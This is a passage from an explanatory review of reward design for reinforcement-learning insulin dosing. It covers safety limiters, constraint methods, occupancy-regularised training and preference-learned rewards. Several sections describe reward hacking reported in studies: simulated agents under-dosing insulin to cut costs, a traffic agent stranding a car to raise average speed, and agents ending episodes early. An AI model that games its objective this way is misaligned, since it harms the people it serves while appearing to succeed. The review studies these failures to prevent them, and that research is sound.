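where $g_t$ is the current reading and $g_{t-1}$ the previous one. The factor $c$ reduces doses at night and is 0.6 between midnight and 3 a.m. If glucose has dropped from 85 to 80 at 1 a.m., the patient gets 38 per cent of the agent's dose. Below 54 the patient gets none.

The formula can also raise a dose. If daytime glucose has risen from 190 to 200 in five minutes, every forecast might exceed 250 within half an hour, and the limiter would then nearly double the agent's dose. A patient whose daytime glucose has dropped from 60 to 55 would still get about 40 per cent of the agent's dose. These figures assume that $c$ is 1 during the day.

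In ten simulated adults, the full system kept glucose in range 72.51 per cent of the time, compared with 69.97 per cent for the same agent without the forecasts and limiter and 69.85 per cent for standard insulin treatment with announced meals. The full system had more time below 70 mg/dL than standard treatment (1.52 per cent against 0.86) and about the same below 54 mg/dL (0.1 per cent against 0.09). In simulated children, the full system did worse than standard treatment.

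The researchers tested the forecasts and the limiter only together, so the limiter's own contribution is unknown. The combination does not seem to have worked mainly by preventing lows. In a test on one adult with random snacks, it raised time in range from 73.33 to 78.81 per cent. The paper also reports that time below range fell from 26.17 to 20.56 per cent, but these figures account for nearly all the time out of range and are almost certainly time above range. Time below range would then be about 0.5 per cent without the combination and 0.6 per cent with it.

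This is less surprising because the forecast covers only thirty minutes, which is too short to include a dose's peak effect. The forecast therefore mostly shows the upcoming effects of earlier doses. The system also doesn't screen doses until its typical forecasting error drops below 15 mg/dL, so the agent lacks this protection earlier in training.

### Does a limit only move the problem?

Someone still has to choose the limit, and a badly chosen limit can fail in the same way as a badly chosen reward. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must choose both a main reward and a measure of harm. They do not claim that their own choices are right, and those choices show how the same problem can recur.

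The experiment's measure of low glucose is the squared distance below 108 mg/dL, so it penalises many readings that are in range. An hour at 90 adds the same penalty as nearly seven minutes at 54. A new policy that replaced that hour at 90 with those minutes at 54 would therefore pass the test, even though it caused more hypoglycaemia. When Philip Thomas explained the method to UMass Amherst, he described the instruction as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia", which doesn't quite match the measure used in the experiment.

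A limit relative to current treatment also depends on how good that treatment is. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial based on the free simulator, requires the new policy to match or beat the starting policy's low-glucose score of −5.4. Under the formula in its code, holding a patient at about 57 mg/dL all day would give the same score. The starting policy scored poorly because some simulated days ended in extreme lows, and the tutorial gives every remaining step of such a day the worst possible score. This removes any benefit of ending an episode early, but the limit still allows a dangerous policy if it is no more dangerous than the starting policy.

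The cost function in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness as many rewards. The researchers set its six weights by hand, and it is meant to penalise lows more than highs. For steady glucose, a reading of 54 mg/dL is penalised 1.7 times as heavily as one of 250. But the penalty for very high glucose grows so quickly that a reading of 400 is penalised more than four times as heavily as one of 40. The daily cost limit of 100 points is also loose, since it would allow almost ten hours at 54 mg/dL, ignoring discounting.

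A limit can be much simpler than this. UMass Amherst describes a version in which a medical researcher looks at glucose traces from past days and marks the days with hypoglycaemia. The researcher has to recognise hypoglycaemia but doesn't need to know which settings cause it, or how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one low. Marking whole days treats a brief dip to 69 mg/dL the same as an hour at 40 mg/dL, but the Seldonian method accepts several limits at once, each with its own confidence level, so the researcher could add a separate limit for severe lows.

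Doctors also already use such limits. The American Diabetes Association's limits on time below 70 and below 54 mg/dL could serve as two constraints without being converted into points. Anyone who knows diabetes can see what these limits permit and object if they are too loose. The 2026 cost function is harder to check, since it took arithmetic to find that it rates a glucose level of 400 mg/dL as worse than one of 40 mg/dL.

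The objection is therefore convincing against a cost function with six hand-set weights, which is in effect a second reward function, but much less convincing against a limit on time below 54 mg/dL. The reward still matters under such a limit, because an agent could meet any limit on lows by giving no insulin. The designer needs either a reward that discourages this or a second limit, on high glucose. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not prevent harms that the user never thought of.

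## The case for limiting how far the reward is optimised

Some researchers assume that every reward function is wrong somewhere and that nobody knows where. A reward usually works for ordinary treatment, because that is what its designer had in mind. It is more likely to fail when an agent drives glucose or insulin to levels that no doctor or existing controller would produce. On this view, the agent may improve on known practice but should not move far from it.

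### Nine flawed rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether flawed rewards do more harm as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes everything that matters but gives some of it too much or too little weight. A reward that penalises low glucose too lightly has this flaw.
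- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something different from what the designer wants, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the time people spend travelling.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing, but only in some places or at some times. A reward that scored glucose only during the day would be an example.

The researchers made agents more capable mainly by giving them larger neural networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

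| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
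| COVID-19 | No political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Atari | Extra penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In one traffic task, agents with small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently, which raised the average speed but meant that the people in that car never arrived. In four of the five harmful cases, but not in the insulin task, the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

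The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew, and three of them had wrong weights. An insulin-dosing reward that undervalues low blood glucose has the same kind of flaw, which evidently doesn't always lead to a worse policy. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on one of these proxies, the Atari reward that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

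### Two glucose tests with opposite rewards

The insulin case needs careful interpretation because its true reward was based on the treatment's expected cost to the patient, not the patient's health. The researchers trained the agent on a measure of glycaemic risk, then judged it by this cost, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by hypoglycaemia and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Agents with larger networks lowered the glycaemic risk further but used more insulin, and the treatment became more expensive overall.

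At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agents must have used a great deal of extra insulin for each visit they prevented. A patient who cannot afford insulin might reasonably prefer the cheaper treatment, but most doctors would call the larger agents' policy an improvement because it led to better health, despite the higher cost.

Two years later, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the task with the roles reversed, training the agent on cost and judging it by health risk. The agent saved money by giving too little insulin, which is a much clearer failure. Other work has since adopted this reversed version, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses preferences to correct the proxy itself.

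Papers on reward hacking cite both versions as their glucose example, but neither shows an agent that neglected hypoglycaemia. In the first, the agents reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia. In the second, the agent under-treated, and the cost formula may even have encouraged it to avoid lows. If the formula uses the same prices as the original, it includes the cost of insulin and of visits caused by lows but not the cost of high glucose, so withholding insulin reduces both costs. Neither paper reports time below 70 or 54 mg/dL. The two tests are useful evidence about optimising a flawed reward in a simulated patient, but not about the neglect of hypoglycaemia that makes insulin dosing dangerous.

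### A proxy that works under ordinary treatment

Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even in cases where optimising the proxy did harm. A strong correlation therefore doesn't make a proxy safe. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by defining the correlation relative to a base policy, an existing way of acting such as a standard insulin controller. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

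Under this definition, a reward that was never correlated with the true reward is not a proxy, and a mediocre result counts as hacking only if the base policy would have done better. The definition also allows the two rewards to disagree completely in states that the base policy never reaches. In the cost example, spending less on insulin might go with good health as long as a competent controller sets the doses. That stops being true when the agent gives too little insulin, which the controller never did.

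The same idea leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $p$ its gain in the proxy. Both gains are differences in discounted average reward, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$g\;\ge\;\frac{p-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Nobody can measure $g$ during training. The right side starts from the gain in the proxy and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The size of the move is the chi-squared divergence,

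$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the same share under the base policy.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance $1-r^2$. A new policy can raise the remainder's average only by visiting different states or choosing different actions, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the increase is at most the square-root term.

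The penalty is larger for moving into states the base policy rarely visits, because the base policy's share of time in each state is in the denominator. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and a new policy spends an extra 10 per cent of the time at some glucose level. If the base policy already spent 10 per cent of the time there, and nothing else changes, the penalty is 0.2 standard deviations, so a proxy gain of 0.3 would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.125. If the base policy spent only 0.1 per cent of the time there, the penalty is 1.9, so the proxy would have to rise by more than 1.9 before the formula guaranteed any true gain.

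Penalising departures from a competent base policy would protect against some failures that the designer never imagined. An agent that overdoses the patient to end the episode has to drive glucose to levels that a competent controller almost never reaches, so the penalty would be very large. If the base policy never reached those levels, the formula gives no guarantee, and the agent should avoid them.

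### Why small changes in dosing are not enough

A simpler way to keep an agent close to known practice is to penalise it at each step for giving doses that the base policy would be unlikely to give in the same state. Developers commonly use a similar penalty when they train language models from human feedback. It suits that training because the usual method treats each response as a single decision, so similar choices lead to similar outcomes.

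An agent that doses insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so small differences add up. Suppose it gives 0.02 units less than the base policy at every step. No single dose looks unusual, but over a day the patient gets nearly 6 units less. In a patient whose glucose falls by 12 mg/dL per unit, that would leave glucose about 70 mg/dL higher unless something corrected the shortfall. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a similar case from their simulations, in which an agent tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy and glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

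They also prove that for almost any penalty on differences in choices, there is a task in which a policy improves its penalised score while earning less true reward than the base policy. In their construction, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one that it can't leave. For example, the base policy might have a 1 per cent chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the new policy a 2 per cent chance. Their choices are almost identical, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states falls from about a half to about a third.

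In an earlier experiment, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies in the traffic and COVID-19 tasks by measuring how much the policies' choices differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one type of flaw.

The alternative is to penalise differences in how often the agent and the base policy reach each state and dose, using the chi-squared divergence from the guarantee. This can't be calculated exactly for a simulated patient with continuous glucose and insulin levels, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and doses from the base policy's. They subtract more from the reward when the discriminator gives a higher probability that a state and dose came from the agent. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

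### Results on the reversed glucose task

The base policy was a network trained to imitate a proportional-integral-derivative controller. The agents started as copies of it and then trained on the cost proxy. The table gives the median health score, in thousands, from five training runs. Higher scores are better. Each penalised method appears at its best setting.

| Training | Health score (thousands) |
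|---|---|
| Cost proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Cost proxy, dose choices kept close | −74.8 |
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Cost proxy, visited states kept close | −54.7 |
| Cost proxy, visited states and doses kept close | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty for departing from its starting policy, the agent did more than eight times worse than that policy. Keeping its dose choices close to the starting policy's prevented this but brought no improvement. Keeping both its doses and the states it visited close to the starting policy's achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, although the agent never received that reward.

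This is strong evidence for penalising states as well as doses, at least in this simulator. Some of the insulin controllers described earlier, such as the patient-specific one, instead keep the agent near the doses in past records, mainly because the records contain little information about other doses. That is a different problem from a flawed reward, and the glucose results suggest that staying near recorded doses may protect less against a flawed reward than it appears to.

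The best method beat the base policy when the penalty's weight was between 0.005 and 0.025. It did worse than the base policy at 0.0025, where it scored −93.3, and at 0.05, where it scored −113.3. The result at 0.05 is surprising because a heavy penalty should make the agent copy the base policy. The discriminator may be the cause, since a heavier penalty also magnifies its errors.

In theory, the right weight is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, but a designer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know $r$. The researchers found the best weight by comparing the trained agents on the true reward. Designers of a real application couldn't make that comparison, and if they could, they could train on the true reward directly instead.

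### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like a contest between two learning programs, but the worst reward has an exact formula. In the same notation as before, the agent maximises

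$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

The main change from ORPO is the $-p^2$ term. Any gain in the proxy requires some move away from the base policy, and this term excludes that required part from the penalty. In the earlier example with a proxy gain of 0.3, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.125 to 0.153.

Liu and colleagues also tested ORPO with and without more thorough training of the discriminator. Their worst-case score assumes a correlation of 0.9 and is scaled so that the base policy scores 0.

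| Policy | Health score (thousands) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −79.7 | 0 |
| ORPO | −49.7 | −27.54 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −48.3 | −8.79 |
| Worst-case training | −48.2 | −1.71 |

The three trained agents have almost the same health outcomes. The new method clearly improves the worst case, but most of that improvement comes from the better discriminator, which also raised the training time from about 7 hours to 37.

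All three worst-case scores are negative, so the theory does not guarantee that any of these agents is better than the base policy. Keeping the base policy would have been the best choice by the standard that the new method optimises. The agents did improve health considerably, but only because the true reward in this task was much more favourable to them than the worst one that the assumptions allow. A designer with a different proxy could not assume that the true reward would be as favourable.

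The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. At every value from 0.1 to 0.6, the trained agent had a worse health score than the base policy, and at 0.1 it scored −169.3. At 0.8 it scored −33.3, the best result in the paper. Assuming a lower correlation means trusting the proxy less, which should make the agent more cautious, so these failures probably come from training rather than the formula.

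Liu and colleagues chose the setting without using the true reward, which makes their comparison more realistic than the original one. They picked a correlation of 0.9, the highest value they tried, because its agent had the best worst-case score. However, for agents that improve on the proxy, as these do, the worst case becomes milder as the assumed correlation rises, so this rule can favour trusting the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of states whose true reward is known.

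The discriminator may also miss rare events. It found no glucose states that the agents visited and the base policy did not, but the researchers warn that it may have failed to recognise them. Severe hypoglycaemia is rare under a competent controller, so such an error could hide the outcome that matters most.

### Keeping the faults of current treatment

An agent that stays close to current treatment may also keep that treatment's faults. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover better treatments that require a state or dose that never occurs under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy uses only states and actions that do occur under the base policy, and the formula still can't guarantee an improvement. They can guarantee a nearly optimal result only if the base policy was already nearly optimal and the new policy doesn't lose much on the penalised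 proxy.

An agent can improve glucose control while staying close to the base policy, because almost every patient already spends part of the day in range and the agent can make those familiar states more common. If $r$ is 0.8 and nothing else changes, raising time in range from 50 to 80 per cent has a penalty of 0.36 standard deviations, while moving the same share of the day into a range that the base policy reached only 1 per cent of the time has a penalty of 1.8. The agents in both glucose studies improved substantially on their base policy while staying close to it.

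The objection is more serious when the base policy already causes many lows, because additional lows are then less of a departure from it. Suppose a new policy adds 5 percentage points of time below 70 mg/dL. The penalty is 0.3 standard deviations if the base policy spent 1 per cent of the time there, but only 0.1 if it spent 10 per cent. The penalty therefore gives the least protection to patients who already have frequent lows and need it most. A designer can reduce this problem by choosing a safer base policy, such as a well-tested controller instead of the patient's own past dosing.

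Even a good base policy gives little protection against a reward that treats high and low glucose alike. In the Tromsø comparison, the squared reward raised time below 72 mg/dL from 2.42 per cent under standard treatment to 4.13 per cent. If that were the only difference between the two policies, the penalty would be about 0.07 standard deviations, which a small gain in the proxy would outweigh. The change matters to the patient, but the penalty is small because the policy spends only slightly more time at glucose levels that already occur under standard treatment. To prevent the change, the designer still needs to weight lows more heavily or limit them separately.

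## The case for learning the reward from patients and clinicians

A doctor may not know how many points to deduct for a reading of 54 mg/dL, but can compare two days of glucose readings and say which day was worse. Some researchers therefore collect such judgements and train a program to find a reward that matches them. Learning from people in this way could correct the weight the designer gave to low glucose, whereas keeping an agent close to existing treatment leaves that weight unchanged.

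### Learning from pairs

The simplest question to ask is which of two runs is better. Researchers usually learn from the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two returns into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Here $R(A)$ is the return of run $A$ under the learned reward. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the prediction more certain. Training adjusts the reward until the predictions match the answers.

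Suppose day A has one hour at 50 mg/dL, day B has four hours at 220, and both are otherwise in range. The reward subtracts 1 point for each hour of high glucose and $x$ points for each hour of low glucose, so the returns are $-x$ and $-4$. If $x$ is 1, the model gives only a 5 per cent chance that a doctor will prefer day B. If nine doctors in ten do prefer it, the best fit is $x = 4 + \ln 9$, or about 6.2, which we can estimate from their choices without asking them for a number.

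### What clinicians' rankings imply

Clinicians have already made judgements like these about real patients. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, asked 330 of them to rank 14-day sensor traces from 225 adults who took insulin. Each trace received 22 rankings, and the clinicians had no instructions about what to look for. The researchers then fitted a formula to the results:

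$$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,V_{\text{low}} + 2.4\,L + 0.8\,H + 1.6\,V_{\text{high}}$$

The four terms are the percentages of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL, from 54 up to 70, above 180 up to 250, and above 250. The index correlated at 0.95 with the clinicians' rankings. Time in range correlated at only −0.11 with time below 54, so it contained almost no information about the most dangerous readings.

The index summarises two weeks of glucose, but it could also serve as a reward if the agent lost 3 points for each reading below 54 mg/dL, 2.4 for each from 54 up to 70, and so on. In the earlier worked example, an agent with this reward would choose a mean glucose of about 135 mg/dL, between the 126 it would choose under Kovatchev's formula and the 150 under Magni's.

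The weights are milder than some doctors might expect. An hour below 54 counts the same as three and three-quarter hours between 180 and 250, and a reading of 30 counts no more than one of 53. In *Glycemia risk index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (Healio, 2022), Michael Kohn, one of the researchers, said, "If the clinician's rankings are right, then the formula is right", and added that the index does not predict patient outcomes. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that the index ignores the time of day, although a low during sleep can be harder to notice.

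### Repairing a written reward

Learning a whole reward from scratch can take many answers. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps a reward that a person has written and learns a correction to it. The steps are:

1. Train an agent on the written proxy.
2. Run this agent and a reference policy, and ask which run is better in each pair. For glucose, the reference policy was again an imitation of a proportional-integral-derivative controller, here learned from a few runs.
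3. Fit a correction, $g$, so that the proxy plus the correction agrees with the answers.
4. Train a new agent on the corrected reward and go back to step 2.

When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could either raise the reward for the preferred run or lower it for the rejected one. The method favours lowering, because many flawed proxies give some bad behaviour too high a reward. It does this by minimising

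$$\text{preference error} + \lambda_1\,\operatorname{avg}\big[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\operatorname{avg}\big[g(\text{preferred run})^2\big]$$

where $g(A)$ is the discounted total of the corrections over run $A$. The first average covers pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, and discourages changes to either run. The second covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred run. Most of the correction then falls on the rejected run.

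A choice between several doses shows why this can require fewer answers. Suppose the proxy ranks a harmful dose first and the best dose second. One comparison with the reference policy is enough to lower the harmful dose's rank, and the agent switches to the best dose. Comparing random pairs from $n$ doses would take about $n/2$ answers on average just to include the harmful dose. But if the second-ranked dose is better than the reference without being the best, the next answer matches the proxy's ranking and the repair stops there.

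In the reversed glucose task, where the proxy is the cost of treatment, each round compared each of 39 stretches of simulated treatment under the agent with each of 39 under the reference policy, giving 1,521 preferences. After two rounds, or 3,042 preferences, the agent did much better than every alternative, including agents that learned a reward from scratch. The alternatives also included agents that trained on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the best penalty. They report total health-risk scores, not time below 70 or 54 mg/dL, so the test does not show how well the method prevents low blood glucose.

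A program, not a person, generated these answers from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, and they could differ from a doctor's in important ways. Each stretch lasted six days and 16 hours, but at the discount factor of 0.99, the first day carries about 94 per cent of the weight. Unless the true reward includes a large penalty for death, the program could also choose a stretch in which the patient dies early, for the same reason that agents learned to end episodes.

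At a minute per pair, a doctor would also need 25 hours to give real answers for one round of 1,521 pairs. Ranking the 78 stretches would supply the same answers with much less work. The clinicians in the study by Klonoff and colleagues ranked traces in a similar way, five at a time.

### Labels drawn by the patient

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) presents PAINT, a system for patients who want to adjust their own controller. The patient looks at a record of past glucose, meals and insulin and draws a line underneath it, high where treatment was close to what they want and low where it was not. The researchers chose this over asking patients to compare pairs of runs because insulin acts slowly, and a choice between two long runs does not show which dose mattered.

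A neural network learns to predict the line and uses it to label the rest of the patient's records. Offline reinforcement learning then trains a policy $\pi$ on those records to maximise the average of

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\big)^2$$

Here $Q$ is the return that the agent expects from a dose under the patient's labels. The second term penalizes differences from an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which the researchers trained on Magni's risk formula. The patient controls $\lambda$ with a slider, and a higher value gives the labels more influence.

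The researchers tested PAINT on three simulated patients: a child, an adolescent and an adult. They used formulas to generate the labels instead of drawing them by hand. In the best-known test, the labels rewarded larger doses of background insulin in the two hours before a usual mealtime. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2 to 44.2 per cent, which the abstract rounds to a 10 per cent gain, and the total Magni risk fell by about 16 per cent.

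But the agent gave the extra insulin after meals, although the labels were meant to teach it to do so before them. Emerson and colleagues suggest that doses before meals varied too little in the records for the agent to learn from. The outcome still improved, and the lower Magni risk suggests that the extra insulin did not cause many lows. The test is nonetheless weak evidence that a patient can teach PAINT a particular strategy.

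A patient can also ask for the wrong thing. One label that rewarded more insulin raised time in range by 6.4 percentage points, more than the two labels based on glucose values, but its total risk was 24,180, compared with 17,560 for a label that rewarded glucose near 125 mg/dL. Three labels meant to reduce lows each cut time below range by 0.6 points.

PAINT was surprisingly robust to labelling errors. Its performance fell significantly only when the researchers reversed the sign of every label. When they added random noise ten times as large as the labels' standard deviation, the agents still did better than agents without feedback.

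The result with reversed labels is only partly reassuring. If 80 per cent of the labels have the wrong sign, the average label is −0.6 times the correct one, so a network that fits this average should learn to reward the opposite of what the patient wanted. If the agent still does well, the labels can't be the reason. Emerson and colleagues point to the conservatism of offline learning and to the controller that produced the records, which already had similar objectives. These factors protect patients from labelling errors, but they may also stop the system from following accurate labels.

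The limit on the policy is a penalty, not a fixed bound on the dose, and moving the slider towards the patient's preferences weakens that penalty. Like other penalties on individual doses, it also lets small differences add up over many doses.

### Rewards inferred from treatment records

Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning try to avoid asking anyone for labels. They assume that doctors already treat patients well and look for a reward that would explain the doctors' choices.

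Asoh, Shiro and colleagues made an early attempt to infer a reward from diabetes records in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*. They used 801 treatment sequences from heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital and classed each visit as normal, medium or severe by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months. The inferred reward was 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for each of the others, which oddly suggests that doctors were not trying to get patients to normal.

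The researchers called this counter-intuitive. They noted that 65 per cent of visits were already in the medium group, so keeping patients there may have been the best their doctors could do. Doctors may also have avoided lower targets because they feared hypoglycaemia, but an average such as HbA1c can't show that. The best policy under the inferred reward did not closely match what the doctors had done.

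Even if a policy closely matched doctors' decisions, the match would not establish what doctors want. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that many rewards can make the same treatment optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every treatment optimal. The paper describes two policies for patients on ventilators, one trained on an inferred reward, that agreed with clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6 and 99.7 per cent of the time.

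Later work tries to relax the assumption that doctors always choose well. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from intensive care records, remove cases in which clinicians departed sharply from their peers, and infer the reward again. This can filter out individual mistakes but not mistakes that most doctors make. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension*, a clinician inspected the inferred reward, confirmed some parts and judged that others might be artefacts. A diabetes specialist could review an insulin reward in the same way before anyone trained a policy on it.

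Doctors' notes contain judgements that their dosing decisions don't show. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the discharge summary. They turned the scores into pairwise preferences and used these to learn a reward from records of 25,370 intensive care stays. On 150 summaries, the model's scores matched those of three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians' scores matched each other (0.910 against 0.917 on a standard measure of agreement).

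Patients whose actual treatment was closer to the learned policy had more days free of organ support. This is an association in past records, so it doesn't show that the policy would have helped. For insulin, a summary might record a seizure caused by low glucose but leave out a dangerous low that nobody noticed overnight.

### A good fit and a poor policy

A learned reward can agree with nearly all its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas (2025) summarises a proof of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Even if the learned reward differs little from the true reward on average over the training data, the resulting policy can have high regret, meaning that it earns much less true return than the best policy. This can happen because the agent moves towards states and doses where the learned reward is highest, and these may be rare in the data.

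If the learned reward has an average error of $\varepsilon$ and a share $p$ of the labelled readings is below 54 mg/dL, the error on those readings can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. With an average error of 0.1 points and one reading in a thousand below 54, the learned reward could overvalue each of these lows by 100 points. An agent that spent 10 per cent of its time below 54 would then receive, on average, 10 points too many per step.

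If the data include every possible state and dose, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the rarer some states and doses are, the smaller the error must be, and a realistic task may require an error too small to achieve. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* also proves that similar failures can occur when a penalty keeps the agent near a reference policy. These worst-case results show that a harmful reward can fit the data, but not that training is likely to find it, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case.

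Reward repair reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It collects new preferences after each round, so people see the behaviour that the latest reward produces. When the researchers trained new glucose agents for much longer than they had during the repair, the policies eventually got worse. The researchers advise training new agents only for as long as they did during the repair. PAINT collects no new data and instead relies on staying near its earlier policy.

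### Severe lows that nobody labels

Rare lows are hard for any learned reward to capture. PAINT can work with 1,000 labelled readings, about two days of data. For a patient within the 1 per cent limit on time below 54 mg/dL, fewer than ten of those readings would be that low on average, and often none would be. PAINT gives uncommon labels extra weight during training, but this helps only if the patient has drawn some.

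Ordinary records can even make lows look good. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* reports data from 147 children in Saudi Arabia who had few lows. Children who spent more time below 70 mg/dL tended to have lower (better) index scores, with a correlation of −0.244, even though the index penalises lows. This is probably because they also spent less time high. A program trained on overall judgements of these children could learn to reward lows unless it had enough data to separate the effect of lows from the effect of highs.

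A label can also reward the wrong response to low glucose. Glucose sensors sometimes give falsely low readings when a sleeping person lies on them, and controllers then cut insulin unnecessarily. To correct this in simulated patients, Emerson and colleagues rewarded larger doses whenever glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. Insulin after these false lows rose from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute, and glucose varied slightly less. But the same formula would reward extra insulin during a real, rapid fall. A patient who remembered the night might label both cases correctly.

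A simulator can supply lows that a patient's records lack, and doctors can judge simulated overdoses without putting anyone at risk. Reward repair shows doctors these lows automatically if the agent causes them often enough. But its 39 stretches cover about 260 days, so if an agent caused one severe low a year, a doctor would probably see at most one per round. The designer could simulate many more days and pick the worst ones for doctors to compare.

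## Is the reward really the cause?

Rewriting the reward, or learning it from doctors, prevents hypoglycaemia only to the extent that the reward causes it. An agent can also overdose the patient because insulin acts with a delay, because the agent has no information about meals, because training went badly, or because another part of the treatment supplies too much insulin. Beolet and colleagues gave the reward a larger role, writing that it "drives entirely the behavior of the RL agents".

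These causes interact. In the earlier worked example, the reward sets the mean glucose that the agent aims for, while delays, hidden meals and sensor errors widen the spread of readings around that mean. The table gives the percentage of readings below 72 mg/dL for three rewards and three spreads.

| Standard deviation (mg/dL) | Minus squared distance from 108 | 1 point in range, 0 outside | Lows cost 5.4 times as much as highs |
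|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 45 | 21.2 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

Replacing squared error with the most cautious reward reduces low glucose by 18 percentage points when the standard deviation is 45, but by less than one point when it is 15. Cutting the standard deviation from 45 to 15 reduces low glucose by 20 points under squared error and by 3 under the cautious reward. No fixed share of the lows can therefore be attributed to the reward, and an experiment can only measure how much the reward matters under particular conditions.

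### Insulin that the agent cannot see

The delay in insulin's effect can cause hypoglycaemia even when no reward is involved. In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) tested a simple dosing rule on a virtual adult. The rule gave 5 units of insulin when glucose was between 190 and 200 mg/dL, one unit less for each 10 mg/dL below that, and nothing below 150. It did not adjust for earlier doses. All ten test episodes ended in hypoglycaemia.

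They then trained three agents on one reward. It gives 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, and subtracts 100 points if the episode ends because glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200. Ending the episode also forfeits all later points, so these agents had no incentive to overdose to end it.

The first agent saw only the current glucose reading. It learned to give too much insulin when glucose was high, and its episodes ended in lows. The second also used its last 15 doses and scored far better, but it often overdosed after meals. The third received the glucose reading and one extra number, an estimate of the insulin still active:

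$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}$$

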